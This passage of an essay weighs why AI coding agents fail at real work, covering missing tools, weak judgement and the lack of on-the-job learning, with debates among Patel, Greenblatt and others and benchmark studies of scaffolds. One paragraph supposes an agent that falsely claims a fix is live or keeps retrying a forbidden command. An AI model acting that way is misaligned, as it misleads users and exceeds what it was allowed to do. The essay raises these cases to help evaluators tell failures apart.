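A single bug can require all of these. Newman recalls that when Google turned on a new search system for its documents, it used about six times the computing power his team had projected. The engineers could build one tool they needed, code to record more data, but each time they had to wait a week or two for it to reach the live servers. They also had to ask the Bigtable team how its system behaved. After months they traced the problem to a few hundred files among hundreds of millions, such as a company picnic sign-up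 sheet that thousands of people could see and kept changing. A cleverer engineer might have needed fewer guesses, but would still have had to wait for each release.

The table applies the same distinction to the Auckland job.

| What is missing | Example | How an engineer gets it | When its absence counts against the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool | A script that imitates a morning in Auckland | Builds or installs it | The agent could have built it and it was worth building |
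| Access | A login to the release system | Asks someone who can grant it | The agent never asked |
| A fact | No releases at the end of the month | Reads it or asks a colleague | The agent neither looked nor asked |

### Which failures still count against the agent

An engineer who lacks a login asks for one rather than building it. The argument therefore extends to access, since a capable agent would notice that it needed the login, find out who could grant it and explain why it was needed. Most agents can at least put such a request in their final message to the user. If the agent reports that the fix is ready and that somebody with permission must release it, it has done what an engineer would do. But the customer still doesn't have the fix, so a test that checks only the finished result would count this as a failure. An agent that falsely claims the fix is live, or tries the same forbidden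 command for an hour, would fail the same test with much less excuse. Evaluators need the trajectory as well as the score to tell these cases apart.

Patel also quotes a broader argument from Byrnes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. To people who say that firms take a long time to adopt new technology, Byrnes replies that skilled immigrants join an economy immediately, and that an AI with human-level abilities could do the same. Patel agrees, and thinks slow adoption is an excuse for abilities that the models lack. The comparison is fair for much of what a new employee does, such as finding her way around and learning whom to ask. But an immigrant also needs some things that only other people can grant. A foreign surgeon with every necessary skill may still have to wait for a licence.

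An agent's failure to build a missing tool is strong evidence of weakness only if a capable agent would probably have built it. Suppose an agent with an engineer's ability would leave a certain tool unbuilt 20% of the time, and a weaker agent 80%. If we see an agent leave it unbuilt, the odds that the agent is the weaker kind rise by a factor of 80/20, or four. If the tool is barely worth the effort, so that even the capable agent would leave it unbuilt 70% of the time, the factor is only 80/70, or about 1.1. If what is missing is a password that neither agent could create, the factor is exactly one, and the failure is no evidence of weakness.

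The argument is strongest when the agent could run code that reached everything the tool needed to reach, the job clearly justified the effort, and an engineer would have built or installed the tool without hesitation. It also applies when the agent could have asked for access or information but didn't. It doesn't apply when an administrator refuses a login, a company blocks access to its interface, or the only person who knows the answer never replies.

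Sometimes an agent fails even though it has the tools it needs, as when one of Kinniment and colleagues' agents ignored its own working email account. Critics of the tooling-gap explanation don't need to argue in such cases that an intelligent agent would build the tools it lacks.

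## The case that agents lack knowledge of the job

A new engineer at the invoicing firm may be intelligent and have a laptop and every login, and still be little use in her first week. She doesn't know that the tax reports share a date function with the invoice page, or that the colleague who maintains the billing code rejects any change that comes without a test. After six months she knows hundreds of such things, many of which nobody wrote down. On the third view, agents fail because they never acquire this knowledge.

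People are also slow to learn a job, but unlike agents, they do eventually learn it. One developer of AI systems, commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, described a designer who left and took with him what he had learned in more than 1,000 hours of conversations. The developer expected the designer's replacement to need 6 to 12 months to become as productive.

### Patel's hundred hours

Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case for this view in June 2025, in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay where he also disputed the tax forecast. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools to help produce his podcast. The models had to make automatic transcripts readable, pick out clips worth posting, and write essays with him a passage at a time. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at these tasks. The tasks are short and involve only reading and writing text, so a missing login or browser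 can't explain the score.

Patel also noticed that the models got better during a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its first few paragraphs would be bad. He would rewrite a paragraph and show it to the model, and its next suggestion could then be good. The model and tools were the same, and only the context had changed. This is the most direct evidence in his essay for the third view, though it is one writer's impression of help with his own prose. When the session ended, the model lost what it had picked up.

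Patel thinks human employees are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and find small improvements as they practise, and less because of their raw intelligence. His video editors became very good without anyone designing a training exercise for each part of their work.

A made-up example shows why this could matter even if the agent starts ahead. Suppose a new employee gets half her tasks right in her first week and then removes a tenth of her remaining errors every week, while an agent gets 70% right and never improves. The agent would score higher on an afternoon-long test in her first week, but she overtakes it after five weeks and gets about 97% right after six months.

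Patel compares the way people now teach models to an absurd saxophone school. A child normally learns the saxophone by blowing into it, hearing the result and adjusting. In Patel's school, each pupil gets one attempt. At her first mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next pupil, who has also never played. Patel says no pupil will learn the saxophone by reading the instructions, however good they become.

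The comparison is a little unfair to the models. A coding agent was trained on an enormous amount of code, so it is more like an experienced saxophonist joining an unfamiliar band than a beginner, and written notes would help that saxophonist a good deal. Patel partly allows for this, since he expects text summaries to work worse outside software, where less of the work is text. But he had trouble with them in software too. When a Claude Code session gets long, the program replaces the conversation with a summary. Claude would then sometimes undo an improvement the two had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for it.

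One critic suggested writing the reason in a comment beside the code, as engineers do for each other. The critic also suggested starting each writing session with a collection of paragraphs that Patel had already corrected. Both ideas take little effort and might well have raised Patel's 5 out of 10, but they work best when somebody can predict which reasons and examples will matter.

Patel argued from his experience that the difficulty of getting normal human labour out of language models, rather than managers being "too stodgy", explains why big companies had not rebuilt their work around them. He guessed that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken had told Patel that he would expect AI to automate white-collar work within five years even if progress stopped then.

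But firms have other reasons to hold back. A reader of the essay asked why anyone would let ChatGPT search their email when the people who wrote to them expected confidentiality. A firm with the same worry may deny an agent access to the messages it would learn the job from, leaving it without the context it needs.

Besides his even bet on taxes by 2028, Patel gave AI a 50% chance of learning any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person by 2032. For that to happen, an AI video editor would need to understand his preferences, channel and audience after six months as well as a human editor would.

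### Whether learning is what holds agents back

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, agreed with much of this in a reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast site but thought AI failed at most useful tasks for other reasons. He said that in software engineering, agents could not match a person who had three hours for the job, and he blamed this on their being bad agents, or "generally dumb/confused". Such a person hasn't had months to learn the firm's habits either, so lack of that experience would not explain why agents do worse.

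That comparison is now out of date, since METR's time horizon had reached nearly five hours by the end of 2025, at least on self-contained tasks. Agents do worse on work inside companies, where the people they compete with do have months of experience. Patel's explanation therefore fits today's failures better than those Greenblatt described, though poor judgement could cause the same failures. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), the podcast host Robert Wiblin counted the nature of the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting advanced AI.

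Greenblatt also disagreed that people learn fundamentally differently from models. His best guess was that an employee notices when something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells her, and adjusts. Reinforcement learning could do much the same for a model. Current models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each piece of feedback (poor *sample efficiency*), but he thought both were differences of degree and were shrinking. He thought a little extra training would probably be enough for Patel's podcast tasks, but nobody had made that into an easy product, so on this account part of Patel's problem was a missing tool.

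Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel agreed that it could be done, but pointed out that the biologist's laboratory prepares slides in its own way and that her next small task would need another training run. People are valuable because a colleague can explain such a task to them once. A custom training run has to save more than it costs, and most of the hundred small judgements in a working day would never save that much.

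Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepted that models don't learn this way but denied that it mattered much. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he argued that AI could keep improving on its present path without continual learning. He expected someone to solve the problem eventually, but thought the result would be a new type of AI rather than a better version of the current one.

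### When agents might learn on the job

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, agreed with Patel about taxes but expected AI to learn on the job much sooner than Patel did. He put the chance at 50% by the end of 2028. He reasoned that AI would soon write code better than any person, which would speed up AI research and bring forward ideas that seemed many years away. Early versions might be crude, with a company retraining its model on recent work every week, then every day, until someone found a better method.

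In December 2025 Patel found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's learning abilities would discover the secret of learning. Kokotajlo replied that the researcher only had to speed up the usual research. He added that a large group of agents might learn a job faster than a person even if they needed 1,000 times more data, because tens of thousands of copies could collect it. He conceded that this wouldn't work for winning a war, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

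The invoicing firm has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Copies of an agent at other firms can learn a lot about invoices, but only this firm has this billing code and this reviewer. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Patel called a task "grindable" if many copies of a model can attempt it at once in identical environments that they can reset. Releasing a change to real customers at the end of the tax year isn't grindable, though fixing a bug in a copy of the code is.

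Patel (2026) has since changed his forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote in November that he expects AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said this was most of a decade away. He changed his mind because AI succeeded at well-defined mathematical problems, and he thinks much of AI research is similarly easy to check. He now expects automated research to produce AI with the kind of general ability people have, which is close to the route he had called implausible.

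He has not changed his diagnosis of today's agents. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), published eleven days later, he repeated that models are less productive because they lack some learning abilities. He said of GPT-6, "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor."

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, answered that Patel and others were moving in the right direction but should have made many of these changes months earlier. He put the chance that AI could fully take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half. The researcher Ege Erdil, who debated Kokotajlo on the podcast in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. Even if the missing ability arrives within a few years, employers don't have it now.

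### Notes and long memories

Today's agents learn between sessions mainly by reading text. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* (Pathways AI, August 2026) describes how the scaffold takes passages from large collections of text files and inserts them into the agent's context when they seem relevant. The passages are often poorly chosen. For instance, Claude's memory system might lead Claude to end an answer about fruit flies by relating it to the user's job search.

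The alternative is *continual learning*, in which the model's weights change as it works. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that it would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. With a few weeks of 2026 left, the agents on sale still rely on notes. One obstacle is that a network trained on new material can lose old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

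In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, Patel wrote that AI can't do whole jobs as well as people if it can only leave itself text files from one session to the next. An experiment by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, described in *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”*, suggests why. Lee gave ChatGPT nine paragraphs of an unpublished essay he had written in 2012. It named him as the author but could not give a specific reason. A model that can't explain how it recognises a style can't write the explanation into a file for its next session. Lee argues that models acquire this kind of unspoken knowledge easily in training but have no reliable way to acquire it afterwards.

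An agent might not need notes if everything from its time on the job fit in its *context window*, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Lee writes that the context window of leading models has stayed near a million tokens for about two years. At Aschenbrenner's rough rate of 240,000 tokens for a week of thought, six months comes to about 6.2 million, not counting the code and email an employee reads. A standard transformer, the design behind most language models, compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. Processing 6.2 million tokens therefore requires about 39 times as many comparisons as processing a million.

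A researcher who replied to Patel in 2025 still thought this was the right approach, and that an agent's career should be one long session. But the researcher admitted that context windows were far too short, that long ones cost too much, and that models gained little from the extra text after the first few examples. The researcher estimated that a software engineer might see a trillion tokens over a career.

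Patel took the idea seriously in June 2026, since context windows might keep growing, but concluded that what a model learns has to go back into its weights. People compress their memory of their first six months on a job instead of keeping a perfect record, and he thinks this helps them apply what they learned to new cases. He also finds it wasteful that between 30% and 50% of an AI company's computing power goes to serving users while the model learns nothing from the work.

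### What an engineer does without being asked

In a January 2026 post on ezyang's blog, Edward Yang argued that a senior engineer looks at a project's setting and decides whether it needs things like crash reports, even if nobody asked for them, while a helpful assistant is there to follow instructions.

Telling a model to behave like a senior engineer doesn't solve this. Yang imagines a very senior engineer hired by a large technology company to lead a multi-year project. Before she starts coding, she collects context by reading the code and documents, talking to people, taking on small tasks and shadowing the staff who handle emergencies. Yang considers three ways an agent might get that context.

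One way to give agents this knowledge is for somebody to write it all down. A smart model might infer the rest from a good description, but each project would need its own. The invoicing firm's engineers would also have to remember what to include, and one who has avoided month-end releases for ten years may not think to mention it.

The second approach is to give the agent instructions for finding information. These would work for many projects, but only people can provide some of the information, and general advice is less useful than specific advice. For example, "Ask who owns the code" is good advice on any project, but an agent given only that advice wouldn't know that the owner insists on a test.

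The third is continual learning, in which the agent joins the team and learns from the work. Yang points out that it would often learn no faster than a person, because neither can gain experience of releasing a feature until they have released one, however long that takes.

He adds that people expect a coding agent to start coding, a difficulty that none of these removes. If it began asking about partner teams and the company's priorities for the next six months, its user would be surprised and might tell it to start coding. An agent could therefore have the tools, the intelligence and the opportunity to learn the job, and still behave like an assistant because that is what people want from it.

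Yang concluded that METR's time horizons might not stay on trend. He expected an abrupt change once a task needs more context than the scaffold can supply during the task. METR's measured horizons have kept rising since, but this hardly tests his prediction, because most of METR's tasks come with the information needed to do them. Work inside a company is a better place to look for the change.

### Karpathy's list

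In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that making agents work would take about a decade. By "agent" he meant something like an employee or intern. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, pointed out that coding agents in the narrower sense, models that run tools in a loop, already existed and were very good. Karpathy's list of what agents lacked draws on all three explanations.

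| What Karpathy said agents lacked | Closest explanation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Enough intelligence | Intelligence gap | He names it directly |
| Skill with images, sound and other media | Mostly intelligence gap | The model perceives them poorly, though a program that turns them into text can help |
| Computer use | Tooling gap and intelligence gap | The agent needs a program to control the screen and the skill to use it |
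| Continual learning | Lack of context | The cause is a limit of the model, whose weights don't change as it works |
| Memory of what people tell them | Lack of context | A notes file, which is a tool, supplies part of it |
| General cognitive ability ("cognitively lacking") | Intelligence gap | The complaint is about the model itself |

None of the six items on the list is an account or a permission. Agents have since gained much better programs for using a computer, as well as scaffolds that keep notes, but these only partly address two of the items.

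Karpathy's own example doesn't fit the third view very well. He found coding agents unhelpful on nanochat, his compact project for building a chatbot from scratch, which he had written in an unusual way. The agents kept misunderstanding the code because they relied too much on the usual way to write such programs. The files already contained the relevant context, but the agents needed to give it more weight than the conventions they had learned. A longer briefing might not have helped.

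### Whether this is really a third explanation

Patel's view could arguably be divided between the other two. An agent without notes, searchable records or memory files lacks tools, while one that can't learn quickly from a little feedback has a weakness in its model. Greenblatt made the second point against Patel. He wrote that people often count how fast someone learns a job as part of intelligence, and that in people this speed goes along with the quick reasoning that IQ tests measure. Models are relatively worse at learning a job than at quick reasoning.

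If we accept Greenblatt's usage, most of Patel's complaint counts as part of the intelligence gap. Patel could agree without changing much of his argument, since he was saying that models lack a basic ability, whatever we call it. The distinction still matters to someone choosing a remedy, because a model that solves harder puzzles may be no better at remembering last month's corrections.

Ignorance can also look like stupidity. In a thezvi post about the Karpathy interview, Mowshowitz wrote that a version of himself who was equally smart but knew far less would "effectively be kind of dumb". If an agent patches only the invoice page, we can't tell from the patch whether it reasoned badly or had no way of knowing about the tax reports.

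The reviewer who insists on a test shows how the cases differ. If her rule is in the firm's handbook and the agent has no way to search the handbook, it lacks a tool. If the agent has read her last three rejections and leaves out the test again, the fault is in the model. If she has never stated the rule and this is the first change the agent has sent her, even a brilliant agent with every tool could easily leave out the test, and so could a new engineer.

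To separate these possibilities, one could give an agent and a new employee the same access and written briefing, then compare their work on the first day and after six months. If both do badly on the first day, the briefing left out something the job requires. If the employee has improved after six months and the agent has not, despite keeping notes throughout, the agent is worse at learning, which most tests of agents don't measure because they cover only the first day.

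## What changes when the tools change and the model does not

It is quicker to test whether agents fail because they lack tools than whether they fail because they can't learn on the job. Researchers have run many models with different scaffolds to see how much difference the tools make.

Most of them used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets a project's code and a real bug report, and has to change the code to fix the bug. Hidden tests based on the project's own fix then check whether the change works.

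*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) was an early paper to argue that language models are a new kind of user and need software designed for them, just as human programmers have editors designed for people. Its scaffold, also called SWE-agent, had special commands for searching a project, editing files and running tests. With it, a model resolved 12.5% of the tasks in the original, larger SWE-bench, far more than earlier systems in which the model couldn't interact with a computer. That comparison shows that access to a computer helps a great deal, but not whether the special commands were better than an ordinary command line.

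### Nineteen agents on the same 500 tasks

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 trajectories that developers had submitted to the benchmark's public leaderboard. The trajectories came from 19 agents, built from 8 scaffolds and 14 models, and almost every agent had tried all 500 tasks.

Changing the model in SWE-agent made a large difference. The resolution rate ranged from 15.1% with Claude 3 Opus to 66.6% with Claude 4 Sonnet. One task needed a one-line fix to Django, a toolkit for building websites. GPT-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet took almost the same number of steps on it in SWE-agent. Claude made one edit and checked it several times. GPT-4 found the right file but made 28 syntax errors in it and never ran the project's tests.

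Changing the scaffold usually made less difference, and the gap shrank as the models improved. The OpenHands scaffold resolved 19.4 percentage points more than SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 3.8 points more with Claude 4 Sonnet. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap between two scaffolds was 0.9 points.

That last gap is between OpenHands and a different scaffold, Sonar, so the three figures don't all compare the same two scaffolds. Some other pairs of scaffolds had larger gaps. Claude 4 Sonnet resolved 76.8% in a scaffold from EPAM-AI, 10.2 points more than in SWE-agent. Kimi K2 did 12 points better in OpenHands than in CodeSweep. So the scaffold still mattered for some fairly strong models.

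Mehtiyev and Assunção also measured how often two agents got the same result on a task. Two agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different scaffolds agreed on 71% of tasks, and two using Opus 4.5 agreed on 93%. Agreement would have risen from 49% to 67% even if the agents' successes had been independent, because agents that usually succeed will usually agree. But agents that used different models in the same scaffold agreed on only 47% to 88% of tasks, so the model seems to have had more influence than the scaffold on which tasks an agent could do.

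### Dividing the credit between model and scaffold

Four of the results make a two-by-two comparison.

| Resolution rate | SWE-agent | OpenHands | Gain from the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.0% | 19.4 points |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.6% | 70.4% | 3.8 points |
| Gain from the model | 33.0 points | 17.4 points | |

Moving from the worst combination of model and scaffold to the best gained 36.8 points, but how much of that gain each appears to contribute depends on which changes first. If the scaffold changes first, it appears to contribute 19.4 points (53% of the gain) and the model 17.4. If the model changes first, it appears to contribute 33.0 points and the scaffold only 3.8 (10%).

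How much each improvement adds depends on which is made first, because their effects overlap. Separately, they would add 33.0 and 19.4 points, or 52.4 in total, but together they add only 36.8. The 15.6-point difference comes roughly from tasks for which either improvement would have been enough, so the gain on those tasks is counted under whichever improvement is made first.

A fair way to divide the credit is to average over both orders:

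model's share = ½ × (33.0 + 17.4) = 25.2 points

scaffold's share = ½ × (19.4 + 3.8) = 11.6 points

Economists call this average the Shapley value. It splits the overlap equally, giving the model about two-thirds of the improvement and the scaffold one-third. But it's a poor guide to what to do next, because someone who already has Claude 4 Sonnet gains 3.8 points by changing to OpenHands, not 11.6.

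The 19.4-point gap may also come partly from a difference between models. Mehtiyev and Assunção warn that developers ran their agents at different times, and Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, in June and October. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, gives a score of 49.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in SWE-agent with added tools, only 4 points below OpenHands. The extra 15 points could have come from the tools or from a newer version of the model. Either way, the figure of 11.6 depends heavily on which result goes in the top left corner of the table.

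### Twelve short fixes that nobody got right

Every agent failed on the same 55 of the 500 tasks. Twelve of these looked easy because the correct fix changed at most ten lines in one file, and human raters estimated each would take less than an hour. Mehtiyev and Assunção read the best agents' trajectories on all twelve. The agents found the correct file every time and edited it in ten cases, but their fixes failed.

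One of the bugs was in matplotlib, a program for drawing charts. On high-resolution screens, matplotlib doubles a chart's dots per inch. When a user saved a chart, the program stored the doubled number, then doubled it again when the user reopened the file, so the number went from 200 to 400 to 800. The correct fix was three lines that stored the original number. The best agent understood the doubling but spent 61 steps trying to prevent it by editing four files in the code that draws on the screen.

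Mehtiyev and Assunção blame ten of the twelve failures on this kind of poor judgement about where to make a change. An agent would make the same mistake in the Auckland job if it patched the invoice page and left the shared date function alone. In the other two, one agent abandoned a correct fix, and another didn't know the right commands for formatting mathematics. A better file editor would not have prevented any of the twelve failures.

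However, some of the tests may have been unfair. In one of the ten, the agent made the fix that the bug report suggested, but the project's developers had chosen a redesign. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found such problems in a newer benchmark, where 141 of 731 tasks had tests that required something the instructions didn't mention. In one task, the agent had to list the applications on a Mac. The test expected the name "Sample", but agents reasonably answered "Sample.app". No agent had ever passed this task, but all five that the researchers ran passed after the missing detail was added to the instructions.

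The change gave those agents a fact they lacked about the job, but their tools and intelligence stayed the same. We don't know how many of the twelve short fixes would become easy with one more sentence in the bug report. But the matplotlib failure looks like poor judgement, because the agent had already worked out what was going wrong.

### The scaffold that nearly doubled a score

The best evidence that scaffolds matter comes from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. The agent receives a paper's code and data, installs whatever the code needs, runs it and answers questions about the output. In December 2025, Sayash Kapoor reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% in CORE-Agent, a scaffold his team built to compare many models. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then put the same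 model in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, and it scored 78%. After Kapoor's team corrected the grading of eight tasks and removed one that was impossible, the score rose to 95%.

Claude Code was also cheaper. The benchmark's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists a cost of $87 for the whole test with Claude Code, while the Opus 4.5 runs that scored 42% cost over $150. Three of the four models that Kapoor compared did better in Claude Code.

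| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Kapoor was unsure why Opus 4.5 gained so much. Anthropic might have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code, in which case some of the gain comes from the model's training. Or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, might have hindered a stronger one.

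The gap was much smaller on a corrected version of the benchmark. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) fixed errors in the tasks, closed off shortcuts and added new tasks, for a total of 39. Opus 4.5 then scored 82.1% in CORE-Agent and 89.7% in Claude Code, a difference of three tasks. Faults in the benchmark probably caused much of the original 36-point gap, but we can't say exactly how much, because the two runs used different reasoning settings and the tasks had changed.

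But GPT-5.4 showed another large gap, scoring 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex and 51.3% in CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent, better than its 92.3% in Claude Code, so CORE-Agent had every tool the tasks required. GPT-5.4 could do nearly all of the tasks in Codex, so its low score in CORE-Agent came from a poor fit between the model and the tools.

This kind of mismatch makes a single scaffold a poor basis for judging a model, and it is a problem for both main explanations of why agents fail. GPT-5.4's 19 failures in CORE-Agent don't show that it lacked intelligence, since it passed almost everything elsewhere. They don't show that it lacked a necessary tool either.

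### How much of a difference is luck

Agents often get a different result when they try the same task again. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) point out that most comparisons of scaffolds run each combination of model and scaffold only once, so nobody can tell a better scaffold from a lucky run. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, then repeated many of the runs with nothing changed.

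On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run typically changed the result on 13% of tasks. Swapping the scaffold also changed the result on 13%, while swapping the model changed it on 26%. Each of the three scaffolds scored highest with two of the seven models, and two scaffolds tied for highest with the remaining model. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code passed 36 or 37 tasks, mini-SWE-agent passed 37 and OpenCode passed 38.

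Forty-five tasks are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Liu and Han calculate that they would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time, so they also ran four of the models on up to 445 easier tasks. Averaged over those models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with an uncertainty of about one point either way.

Changing the scaffold did affect some models' scores. Qwen3.8-27B, a small model, scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other scaffolds. The likely cause is that its answers sometimes hit a length limit, and Claude Code prompted it to continue while OpenCode did not. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. A team that tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

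METR got similar results after readers asked whether its time horizons were too low because it used its own simple scaffolds instead of commercial ones. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no significant improvement from either product. When METR resampled its results many times to allow for chance, Claude Code beat METR's basic loop in 50.7% of the samples with Opus 4.5, and Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5% with GPT-5. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its time horizon.

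Commercial scaffolds such as Codex are designed for use with a person present, which may have hurt their performance. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more work, though no user was there to reply. Still, METR's result makes it harder to credit the rise in time horizons to commercial scaffolds, as Marcus partly did in writing about harnesses. The result doesn't test his point about code interpreters, because METR's simple scaffolds also let the model run code.

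Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For each model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Liu and Han found that costs differed between scaffolds by a factor of three to four with one model and by under 10% with another. A firm might therefore have good reason to switch to a cheaper scaffold even if it solves no more tasks.

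Some published gaps are far larger than these. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which five scaffolds around one model differed by 27.4 points. But one scaffold in that study scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so we can learn little about a scaffold from its score when it is only minimally connected.

### Agents with only a command line

These comparisons help answer the question SWE-agent raised in 2024. Contributors to that project later released mini-SWE-agent, which has none of SWE-agent's special commands. The model types ordinary commands and reads the output.

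According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, mini-SWE-agent resolved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Opus 4.5. The special commands of 2024 had produced 12.5% on the original SWE-bench, which contains tasks that reviewers later removed as unclear or unfair, so the scores are only roughly comparable. But the increase from 52.8% to 76.8% came within the same scaffold, which offered little more than a command line.

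Extra tools also added little for the strongest models in Liu and Han. Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent, yet Opus 5.5 did about equally well with both. Liu and Han also tested Claude Code without its file-editing tools, and then with those tools but without the command line. Each time, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score on the 45 hardest tasks, evidently by editing files with the tools it still had.

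Weaker models can need more help from tools. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built one scaffold and changed its parts separately. They tested four models with either a command line alone or a command line plus ready-made tools for reading, searching and editing files. The tools helped models that were poor at using the command line. Models that were good at it did about as well without the tools, often at much lower cost, because they could combine several operations in one command. The tools came with automatic error checks after each edit, which may account for some of the benefit.

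Fan and colleagues found the same pattern for planning. Maintaining a written plan helped weaker models keep working long enough to attempt a fix. With stronger models, it mostly saved money by reducing repeated checks. Yang and colleagues may therefore have been right about the models of 2024, even though the best current models hardly need a special interface for this kind of work.

Dan and colleagues saw something similar when they compared mini-SWE-agent with two scaffolds that had more tools. Across the three scaffolds, GLM-5.3's score varied by 0.9 points and Kimi K3's by 1.7. The score of a weaker model, Inkling, varied by 7.5 points, but its lowest score did not come from mini-SWE-agent. All three models solved most of the tasks, which left little room for any scaffold to improve their scores.

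### Small models in the wrong scaffold

Firms that can't send their code to an outside company may run a small model on their own computers. The choice of scaffold makes a large difference to how well these models perform. Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026), in *Pairing Matters*, tested three of them in six scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a model's scores in its best and worst scaffolds was 28 points for one model, 37 for another and 44 for the third.

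SWE-agent has more specialised tools than mini-SWE-agent, but they did not help every model. Qwen3-Coder-Next resolved 57 tasks in mini-SWE-agent but only 22 in SWE-agent. Devstral-Small did better in SWE-agent, resolving 31 tasks compared with 22 in mini-SWE-agent, and GLM-4.7-Flash did about equally well in both.

In two of the scaffolds, the model can't freely run commands. Agentless takes it through fixed stages of finding the fault and writing a fix, while AutoCodeRover gives it a limited set of searches. GLM-4.7-Flash resolved 23 and 28 tasks in these, compared with between 42 and 51 in the four scaffolds with a command line. That is a substantial gain from command-line access, though the scaffolds differ in other ways too. Results for Qwen3-Coder-Next were mixed, and it did better in Agentless than in SWE-agent.

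Zhao and colleagues then sorted all 1,100 failures into five types.

| Type of failure | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent went in circles or used up its budget | 386 | 35.1% |
| The fix was wrong or incomplete | 362 | 32.9% |
| The agent didn't check its work properly | 141 | 12.8% |
| The agent changed the wrong files | 129 | 11.7% |
| The exchange between model and scaffold broke down | 82 | 7.5% |

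In a broken exchange, the scaffold might fail to carry out the model's request or lose a finished fix. These are the clearest cases of faulty tools, but they are a small minority of the failures. Two AI models sorted the failures and agreed on only 71% of them before a further review, so the exact shares are uncertain.

The scaffold also affected the other types of failure. Qwen3-Coder-Next went in circles or ran out of budget in 95% of its failures in SWE-agent, compared with 32% in OpenHands. The exchange hadn't broken down in these cases, but something about SWE-agent made the model much more likely to get stuck. The share of failures that a better scaffold could prevent is therefore probably well above 7.5%.

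A better model also helped. In OpenHands, Claude 4 Sonnet resolved 68 of the same 100 tasks and GPT-5 resolved 70. The best of the 18 combinations with small models resolved 63.

### Ninety builds of one application

Fixing a bug in existing code is only part of a software job. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Mehta (2026) had agents build a whole application 90 times from the same detailed specification. The application was an online board where a team can post cards, comment on them and drag them between columns. A person checked 14 features of each build. If a feature failed, he told the agent what had gone wrong but not how to fix it.

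Some agents had Playwright, which let them open the application in a browser, click around and look at screenshots. With Claude Opus 4.7, Playwright raised the median cost by 42% at the lower of two reasoning settings and by 68% at the higher, but the builds worked no better. Most of the extra cost came from rereading the conversation, which the screenshots had made longer.

More reasoning was a better use of money. Raising the reasoning setting increased the number of builds that worked perfectly the first time from 5 of 18 (28%) to 16 of 18 (89%), for 9% to 29% more money. The model and tools were the same, so this supports Aschenbrenner's second remedy, more thinking, over his third, more use of a computer. The gain was less dependable when the agents also had a one-paragraph instruction to make the application look polished. Only one of six such builds was perfect at each setting. Including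 them, the share of perfect builds rose from 25% to 71%.

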